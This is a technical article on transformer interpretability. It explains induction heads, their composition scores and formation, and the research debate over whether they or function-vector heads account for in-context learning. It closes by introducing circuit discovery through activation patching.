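Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that already contains the output of the first. Demidov and Goswami (2024), in *Induction*, distinguish three ways for this to matter, according to which of the later head's matrices picks up the earlier head's output:

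- Q-composition, through $W_Q$, changes the later head's queries and so affects where it attends.
- K-composition, through $W_K$, changes its keys, which also affects where it attends.
- V-composition, through $W_V$, changes what it copies.

V-composition is mathematically the simplest of these, because two successive movements of information combine into one. The two heads act like one "virtual attention head" whose attention pattern is $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and whose output-value matrix is $W^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}$. For a model with two layers of twelve heads, path expansion gives one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual heads. To test whether so many small terms might add up to something important, Elhage and colleagues removed all the virtual heads at once by rerunning the model with its attention patterns frozen. The effect on the loss (the measure of prediction error) was small.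 Q- and K-composition can't be reduced to virtual heads in this way, because they change the attention patterns themselves.

To measure how strongly two heads compose, Elhage and colleagues use a ratio of matrix sizes. The Frobenius norm $\lVert M \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$, the K-composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\, W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK} \rVert_F \; \lVert W^{h_1}_{OV} \rVert_F}.$$

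The Q-composition score replaces $W^{h_2}_{QK}$ with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces it with $W^{h_2}_{OV}$. The score is zero if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes to. It can reach 1 only in special cases, so it should not be taken as a percentage. Two heads that use the same 64 directions with equal strength score $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Randomly oriented matrices in a 768-dimensional stream score around $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected by chance.

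In their diagram of these scores for one two-layer model, the only composition that stood out was K-composition between a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads were the induction heads. Olah later reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram, and that the model's heads composed more than it had shown. In the corrected version, the link to the previous-token head is just as important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

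### The algorithm on A B C A

Suppose a text reads A B C A and the model has to predict the next token. B followed A last time, so an induction head should raise the logit of B. But the position holding B initially contains no information about A. Two heads working in sequence can solve this problem.

The following small model has weights chosen by hand. Its residual stream has six entries, three that record the current token and three that start at zero. Token A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1).

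**First layer.** A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there into the empty entries. At the second position, the stream now holds B together with the mark "preceded by A". In matrix form, with $I$ for the 3-by-3 identity matrix,

$$W^{\text{prev}}_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Nothing precedes the first position, so its mark stays empty. (Real models often place a special start token there.)

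**Second layer, attention.** The induction head makes its query from the current token and its keys from the marks, so it scores highly wherever a mark matches the current token:

$$W^{\text{ind}}_{QK} = 8\begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Position | Token | Mark | Score from the second A | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | 8 | 0.9990 |
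| 3 | C | preceded by B | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | 0 | 0.0003 |

The share for B is $e^8/(e^8+3) = 2981/2984 \approx 0.999$.

The second-layer head copies the token it attends to, using its OV circuit to raise that token's logit. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, B gains 4.995, while A and C gain less than 0.01 each. With no other contributions to the logits, the model would give B a probability of about 99%.

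The composition scores of this miniature pair match the pattern described for real pairs. The K-composition score is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, the value for two heads that share three equally strong directions. The Q-composition and V-composition scores are both zero because the induction head's queries and values do not depend on the entries that hold the marks.

Path expansion gives the same account for any choice of weights. If a previous-token head attends entirely to position $j-1$ from position $j$, the induction head's score contains the term

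$$t_i^\top\, \underbrace{W_E^\top\, W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\, W^{\text{prev}}_{OV}\, W_E}_{\text{matching matrix}}\; t_{j-1}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token *before* each token the head could attend to. Elhage and colleagues describe this as shifting the key by one token. A and B can be any tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in training.

The longer the text, the higher the match must score to hold the same share of attention. With 2,047 other positions instead of three, a score of 8 would put only 59% of the attention on B, and restoring 99.9% would take a score of about 14.5. If A occurred twice before, once followed by B and once by D, the miniature head would split its attention evenly between B and D. When A had not occurred before, the real heads attended to the start token, where they had little to copy.

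### Tests for induction heads

The algorithm needs a matching matrix that gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens and an OV circuit that makes each token raise its own logit. In the miniature model, both matrices are multiples of the identity. The matrices in real models are too large to inspect entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues summarise them by their eigenvalues.

An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a matrix $M$ is a number for which some nonzero list $v$ satisfies $Mv = \lambda v$. If $M$ is an OV circuit and $\lambda$ is positive, then $v$ describes a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, such as the set of all plural words. The sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values summarises how positive they are. This ratio is 1 when all the eigenvalues are positive and near 0 for a random matrix, which has roughly as many positive eigenvalues as negative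 ones. By this kind of measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were clearly copying.

All the induction heads in the two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices. Elhage and colleagues had selected these heads for their K-composition, but that did not guarantee the result, because a composition score only measures size and a large matching matrix could have had negative eigenvalues. For the same reason, the miscalculated scores in the original diagram don't undermine this result.

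Positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying, though. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet the −1 in its corner means that the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat the measure as strong evidence that happens to agree with their inspection of the weights.

The other kind of test is behavioural. Researchers feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. Knowledge of which words usually follow which doesn't help here, so a head that predicts the second copy correctly must be relying on the repetition. Elhage and colleagues tried this with a random sequence repeated three times, and their induction heads attended to the right places.

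In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), this test became the definition. An induction head is any head that does two things on repeated random tokens:

- Prefix matching: it attends from the current token to the token that followed an earlier occurrence. The score is the average share of attention that goes to such positions.
- Copying: it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

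Both are matters of degree, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. In small attention-only models, the behavioural scores correlated well with the eigenvalue measures. The behavioural definition also works for models whose weights nobody can interpret, and Tom Lieberum used it to find likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. However, two heads can meet the definition through different mechanisms.

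Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the mechanism more directly in a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues. Redwood trained its own two-layer attention-only models and replaced each head's attention pattern with the one the theory predicts. Ablating a head raises the model's loss, and Scherlis measured how much of that increase the predicted pattern avoided. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attended to the previous token avoided 99% of it. For the induction head, a pattern based on exact matches of one token avoided only about 65%, and allowing matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points. The remaining quarter or so of the induction head's contribution came from attention that the theory did not predict. Redwood researchers later examined this remainder with a stricter method called causal scrubbing.

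### Why one layer is not enough

In the miniature model, the first layer had to add information about the preceding token to the position of B. Olsson and colleagues argue that ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, because a head computes each attention score from the contents of only two positions, and in the first layer the position of B contains no information about the token before it. Their one-layer models never formed induction heads.

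They also tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In "smeared key" models, each key is a mixture of a position's own key and that of the position before it:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training and $\sigma$ keeps the proportion between 0 and 1. This gives a head the shifted key without needing an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, an improvement that otherwise appeared only in models with two or more layers.

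A mathematical limit comes from Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the number of dimensions each one works with, $p$ the number of bits used for each number and $n$ the length of the text. Any one-layer transformer that solves the task must satisfy

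$$h \cdot m \cdot p \;\ge\; c\, n$$

for some constant $c$. Two layers can solve it with a fixed number of heads and dimensions and with $p$ growing only as the logarithm of $n$.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1$ to $f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and wants to know the bit at that place, but only Alice can send anything. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, the message has to be at least $k$ bits long. Now arrange the bits in a text

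$$e_1\, f_1\, e_2\, f_2 \,\ldots\, e_k\, f_k\; ?$$

where Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e$ to 0. The text ends in "?", so the correct prediction is the token that followed the earlier "?", which is exactly the bit that Bob wants.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can therefore summarise the contribution of all the $f$ tokens by sending their own weighted average, which takes $m$ numbers, and their total weight, which takes one more. Bob adds the contribution of the $e$ tokens and finishes the calculation. For $h$ heads, the message takes some constant times $hmp$ bits. It must have at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A second layer removes this limit because the first layer can mark each $f$ with the $e$ before it, so Alice can't prepare the summary without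 Bob's tokens.

Sanford and colleagues let the final step of the model be any function, so adding an MLP layer after the attention layer would not help. But the theorem is about growth, and at ordinary sizes it alone does not exclude a one-layer solution. A layer with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp \approx 147{,}000$, well above the 2,048 tokens that Elhage and colleagues' models could take in. One-layer models of this size fail in practice for the reason Olsson and colleagues give, and because training doesn't find a way around it. *Attention with Markov* reports the same difference between one-layer and deeper models on artificial sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Models with two or more layers consistently formed induction heads to estimate each sequence's own bigram statistics, while single-layer models learned fixed statistics and often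 got stuck predicting only how common each token was overall.

Two layers with one attention head each are enough to form an induction head, given suitable weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained such a model to recall the label paired with an item earlier in a list, and left out MLP layers because they did not help with the task.

### Matching on longer phrases, positions and meanings

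Matching a single token is an imprecise way to find the right place in a text, since a word like "the" may occur many times. Some induction heads, including Redwood's, therefore match several tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough to match any fixed number of preceding tokens, whereas an earlier construction used three.

GPT-2 showed signs of a different mechanism, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. This model adds position information to the residual stream, so heads can copy it. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, 1. The induction head turns this into a query for position 2, where it finds B. Because the shift by one happens in the query, the two heads are linked by Q-composition, and B's key needs no mark. A test on repeated random tokens would not distinguish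 this head from one that uses marked keys.

Other heads match by meaning. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helped to translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier version of the sentence that was due to be translated next, even when word order differed. On repeated random tokens it had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and the researchers suspected that later layers processed its output. Another head handled lines built from word categories, such as a month followed by an animal, each with a numerical label. At "January bird" it attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which has the same pattern, and mostly ignored "grey bird", which shares a word but not the pattern. On a range of such problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

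In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models largely use different heads to copy tokens and to copy meanings. They studied four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b, which splits the word "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". If a head raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w", it is probably carrying information about the whole word. To find such heads, they took each head's output from a prompt that repeated a passage ending in a multi-token word and inserted it into a run where the passage was not repeated. They then measured how much the probability of the word's second token rose.

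The heads with the largest effects, called concept induction heads, tended to attend to the last token of a word, where models often gather information about the word's meaning. Token induction heads attended to the next token, as in the standard algorithm. A few heads did some of both.

Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group of heads by replacing their activations with averages. Without its top concept heads, Llama-2-7b was worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but it copied random tokens as well as before. Removing the top token heads had the opposite effect. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, presumably because both routes work for them. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it would normally copy word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. The division was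 less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and in Llama-2-7b it was weaker for single-token words.

An induction head can match on meaning and still copy in the ordinary way. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that was active on poetry. At the word "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream". They split the head's inputs into learned features and found that the query side represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, while the key side represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV side copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. In the same model, heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched on relationships, such as that between aunt and uncle or between the first items of two lists.

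### What the weights leave out once MLP layers are present

All the formulas above require everything between the tokens and the logits to be linear once the attention shares are fixed. MLP layers break this because their neurons apply a nonlinear function, so the weights cannot simply be multiplied through them. The matrix $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$ can still be computed for any head in a full model, but beyond the first layer it describes only what the head does with the original tokens, not with what MLP layers have added to the residual stream.

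Elhage and colleagues point out that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Their method could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers, which was one reason they defined these heads by behaviour. They could show that heads in large models behaved like those in small models, but not that the mechanism was the same.

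A partial solution is to expand the score in terms of learned features instead of tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. If feature $a$ has activation $f_a$ at the current position and feature $b$ has activation $g_b$ at an earlier one, with directions $u_a$ and $v_b$, then the score contains

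$$\sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b \; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, v_b,$$

and each term shows how much one pair of features contributed.

One analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku used a prompt that mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The circuit had the usual two steps. Some heads moved information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and later heads used it to attend from the second "Aunt" to that "Sally". However, the later heads searched both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. The first step also depended on more than position. The earlier heads linked "Sally" to "Aunt" largely because features for first names matched features for a title before a name, though the analysis did not examine positional effects.

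Kamath and colleagues tested the account by suppressing the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This required suppressing the feature in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads at once. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that other heads normally compensate when some fail. A diagram with one previous-token head and one induction head therefore considerably simplifies how this model repeats a name.

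A head may also respond to a meaning that has little to do with the visible token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". The later head read them there, which is another case of K-composition, and it tended to link a place to something that did not belong with it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the share of attention on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

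Feature pairs explain a position's score but don't directly explain how much attention it gets, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues could list the features that counted against a position, but they had no automatic way to pick out the important ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, which splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

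## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's use of relevant text in its prompt to predict better or take on new tasks, without any change to its weights. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their hypothesis covers more than the literal repetition of phrases, because they suppose that large models contain circuits that work in the same or a similar way but match loosely. On reaching A, such a circuit finds something similar to A earlier in the text and predicts something similar to what followed it.

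### Two meanings of in-context learning

In one sense of the term, in-context learning means that a model's loss falls as a text goes on. The loss at a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Olsson and colleagues compared the average loss $L_t$ at two positions $t$ in the text:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

They called this the in-context learning score and subtracted in the opposite order. The name and sign used here come from later work. The score is measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets, on geometric average, about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

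The other sense of in-context learning is few-shot learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, followed by an unsolved one. Researchers measure how often the model gets the unsolved one right.

Olsson and colleagues used the first meaning because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it doesn't isolate particular abilities, but expected it to correlate with few-shot learning on average. Much of the later disagreement is about whether this correlation holds.

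### Six lines of evidence

The evidence came from 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Some of the models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and the "full-scale" ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

The first line of evidence is that induction heads formed at the same time as the token-loss difference jumped. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, roughly between the 2.5 billionth and the 5 billionth token, and then stayed there. The change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss curve, and Olsson and colleagues called it a phase change. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not show the jump.

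The researchers also looked at which predictions changed, using the opening of a Harry Potter novel. After the jump, a model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes. But the evidence is correlational, and the match in timing is less precise for the full-scale models, since the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each.

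The second line of evidence comes from changing the architecture. The smeared-key models described earlier showed the jump even with one layer, and showed it sooner than usual with two. This shows that the jump depends on the ability to match on the preceding token. It is weaker evidence about large models, which could also have other mechanisms.

The third and strongest line of evidence comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Removing them also reduced the difference in small models with MLP layers, but heads in those models can also act through the MLP layers, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models. Larger models have more heads and each test takes more computation, so the total computation grows faster than the number of parameters.

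In these ablations, removing most of the other heads made the token-loss difference larger. This is probably because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or by copying. Damaging that knowledge leaves more for copying to contribute, which can raise the model's score on this measure even as its predictions get worse.

The other three lines of evidence are more indirect. Some induction heads in a large model do more than literal copying, like the translation head described earlier. A procedure that looks up similar earlier cases should also work better as the text provides more of them, so induction heads can be expected to contribute to in-context learning. Finally, small and large models both went through the jump, which was about the same size in each, so the simplest assumption is that it had the same cause.

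Olsson and colleagues graded each line as evidence that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning:

| Line of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous jump | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changed architecture | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
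| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Abstract copying | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Continuity with size | Does not apply | Does not apply | Analogy only |

They were more confident that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning. They rated the ablation evidence for this weaker claim as strong in both kinds of small model, and the mechanistic evidence as medium in large models.

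The main argument that induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning is that they form when the ability appears and that removing them harms it. Both claims hold for small attention-only models when in-context learning is measured as the difference in loss between early and late tokens, but they are less certain for larger models and few-shot tasks.

### Why the heads form suddenly

Training adjusts weights in small steps, so a sudden change needs explaining. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied one such change in two-layer attention-only models. Each training example showed two images with labels, then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The labels were reassigned at random in every example, so the models could succeed only by finding the matching image and copying its label. For a long time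 the models guessed between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. Then accuracy rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Using a method they call clamping, Singh and colleagues fixed chosen activations throughout training at the values a finished circuit would produce, and watched how the rest developed. They found that three parts have to develop together: the first-layer heads that copy from the previous position, the induction head's matching of queries to keys, and its copying of the label.

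When they clamped any two of these in the right combination, the remaining part developed smoothly. The jump came from the interaction. Suppose, as a simplified version of their mathematical model, that the strengths of the three parts are $a$, $b$ and $c$, and that the circuit works fully when their product is 1. The loss and the rate at which training increases $a$ are then

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (1 - abc)\,bc.$$

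If all three strengths start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. With $b$ and $c$ clamped at 1, it is 0.9, ninety times as high. Each part therefore gets little training signal until the others are partly in place, and then all three speed up together.

Adding image classes to the training data delayed matching, adding labels delayed copying, and either change postponed the jump. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives similar evidence from a model simplified to 19 trainable parameters. Three of them together formed an induction head and drove the fall in loss, and training only those three produced almost the same loss curve.

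These experiments establish the first premise for tasks that a model can solve only by matching and copying. Predicting ordinary text requires many other abilities, so something else could develop at the same time. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the jump may be the point at which a model learns to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. Induction heads and in-context learning would then appear together because they share a cause.

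Another of their observations makes the first premise doubtful for few-shot learning. After the jump, the token-loss difference was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Few-shot learning improves greatly with model size, so a measure on which both models score about the same cannot track it well.

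### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, carried out the ablations that the original work lacked and measured few-shot accuracy directly in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the activations of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

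In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair of letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they did not. In another, it had to label pairs such as "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) differently from pairs such as "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession). The table gives accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%.

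| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% induction | Random 1% | Top 3% induction | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating the 1% of Llama's heads with the highest induction scores removed 63.8% of this benefit, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. On a sentiment task, the benefit disappeared and the examples made the model slightly worse. But for hate speech detection in Llama, ablating induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

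Crosbie and Shutova then left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the letter task, this reduced Llama's accuracy to 65.3% at the 1% level, most of the way to the result of full ablation. This ties the damage to the heads' matching behaviour rather than to an unrelated function they might also have. They ran this test only on the abstract pattern tasks, and they point out that no such ablation can show that induction heads are the only mechanism.

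Later studies found similar effects of varying size in other settings. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial drop after ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing only the strongest induction head from each of eight small models impaired copying from the prompt clearly in some of them but only weakly in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did at least comparable damage.

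A head can be important even if removing it has little effect. In the image task, Singh and colleagues found that their model stayed at around 98% accuracy without its strongest induction head, because weaker ones made up for the loss. The model also scored around 98% with that head alone. Removing heads one at a time can therefore miss a mechanism that several heads share.

An ablation can also attribute an effect to one head when it partly depends on others. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "context matching heads", which help to infer the hidden rules that generated a sequence. Ablating them made both the model's predictions and its induction heads' attention less accurate. On such sequences, the induction heads may output the answer, but other heads help find it.

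### Function-vector heads

Another candidate mechanism for few-shot learning is the function vector, a compact representation of a task, such as "give the capital", that a few attention heads compute from the examples in the prompt. Two groups independently found that adding such a vector to a model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced a single head's activation with its average $\bar a$ over correct prompts for that task. The head's score is the resulting improvement in the prediction of the correct answer $y$:

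$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ a := \bar a) - f(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}),$$

where $f$ measures how strongly the model predicts $y$. A head scores highly if its average activation alone carries enough information about the task to repair the damage.

The top 2% of heads by function-vector score were mostly different from the top 2% by induction score. The two sets had no overlap in seven models and 5–15% overlap in the others. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so ablating many induction heads also removes some function-vector heads.

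To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads with high induction scores but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. They also did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function-vector heads still reduced it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

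The token-loss difference gave the opposite result. In models with at least 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap was smaller in larger models. So whether the second premise is true depends on which kind of in-context learning is meant.

Two differences could help explain the large drops that Crosbie and Shutova found. They did not spare function-vector heads, so part of the damage could have come from those. Their tasks also favoured copying, because the correct answer was always a label that already appeared in the prompt. An induction head that finds a similar example can copy its label, but it can't do this when the examples give the capitals of Greece and China and the question is about Egypt. Repeating the label tasks with the function-vector heads spared would help show which difference matters more.

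Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the comparison in three models at the 3-billion-parameter scale: an ordinary transformer, one that started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and one that applied a single block of layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, but the token-loss difference was harmed more by removing induction heads.

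They also measured the damage at each position in the text. The damage from removing function-vector heads levelled off early, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing, as expected if longer text gives them more to copy. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, even for few-shot tasks. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads were copies of two heads that had formed before it grew. Which heads matter most may therefore differ between transformers of the same size but different architecture.

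### Whether few-shot learning needs induction heads to develop

Ablating a finished model shows what its heads do at the end of training, but their role could have been different earlier. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven of their models through training and found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising long after those heads' scores had levelled off.

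Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores during training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective one. If so, induction heads could be essential to the development of few-shot learning even though a trained model can do without many of them. They also consider that these heads may combine induction with other functions, and that their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. This explanation fits less well with their finding that removing function-vector heads with low induction scores harmed performance.

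Testing the developmental idea requires changing how a model trains. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for copying, and compared it with an ordinary one. If a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, the second token of the repeated pair did not count towards the loss. In a text that mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice, for example, the model gets no training signal for predicting the second "Dursley". This rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

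At the end of training, the altered model's accuracy at copying repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, and that head developed gradually. A control model that excluded the same number of tokens at random copied about as well as the ordinary one 5,000 steps into training, so losing a third of the training signal does not explain the difference.

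Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers rather than ones copied from the prompt. The altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. In some tasks, though, the right answer was also the answer to one of the examples. When they ruled this out, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. On three tasks that involve whole sentences, the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, so most of its apparent success there had come from repeating answers from the examples. The altered model still developed function-vector heads, and it gained few-shot ability at about the same point in training as the ordinary one.

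This is the strongest evidence against the idea that the jump gives rise to few-shot learning in general. The ability appeared at the expected time without the jump, so when the two coincided earlier, they probably happened at the same stage of training without one depending on the other.

The experiment also shows that the token-loss difference mainly measures copying. In the altered model, the token-loss difference got worse during training, even as few-shot ability developed. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared. Rough arithmetic makes this plausible. If copying can predict a third of the tokens at position 500 and hardly any at position 50, a rise of 0.25 nats in the token-loss difference requires an improvement of only 0.75 nats on the repeated tokens, which means slightly more than doubling the probability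 the model gives them.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to increase induction activity by inserting short strings of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance did not reliably improve. On simple tasks such as choosing or transforming words, the largest model did best when trained only on natural text. Ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer still reduced performance more than ablating random heads, and the models trained on natural text had the largest relative drop. The additional induction activity seems to have been largely redundant.

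Neither experiment rules out a role for induction in the development of few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues' altered model could still copy to some extent, and a small amount of early induction might be enough to help other heads form. A stricter version, which also excluded repeats of merely similar tokens, reduced copying by 89%. When the examples did not contain the answer, this version and the ordinary model differed clearly on 26 tasks, and the stricter version still did better on 16 of them. But absolute accuracy was low on many tasks, and the largest model the researchers trained this way had 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities that only larger models have could develop differently.

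## Finding a circuit by changing activations

Researchers can identify induction heads before ablating them by testing the model on repeated random tokens. Most behaviours have no such test, so researchers have to search the whole model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model used in much of this work, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. Each can pass information to any later one, which gives about 32,000 connections, or edges, if a head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

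The weights show which of these edges could carry information but, as with induction heads in models with MLP layers, they rarely show which ones do so on a given text. To find out, researchers use an intervention, in which they run the model, change one activation partway through, and measure how the output changes. This measures the activation's causal effect, but only for the kind of text used in the experiment.

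### Clean and corrupted prompts

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow that earlier circuit studies had followed without naming it. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produce it and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. They decide how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLP layers. Then they replace activations, one after another, to find which parts the behaviour needs.

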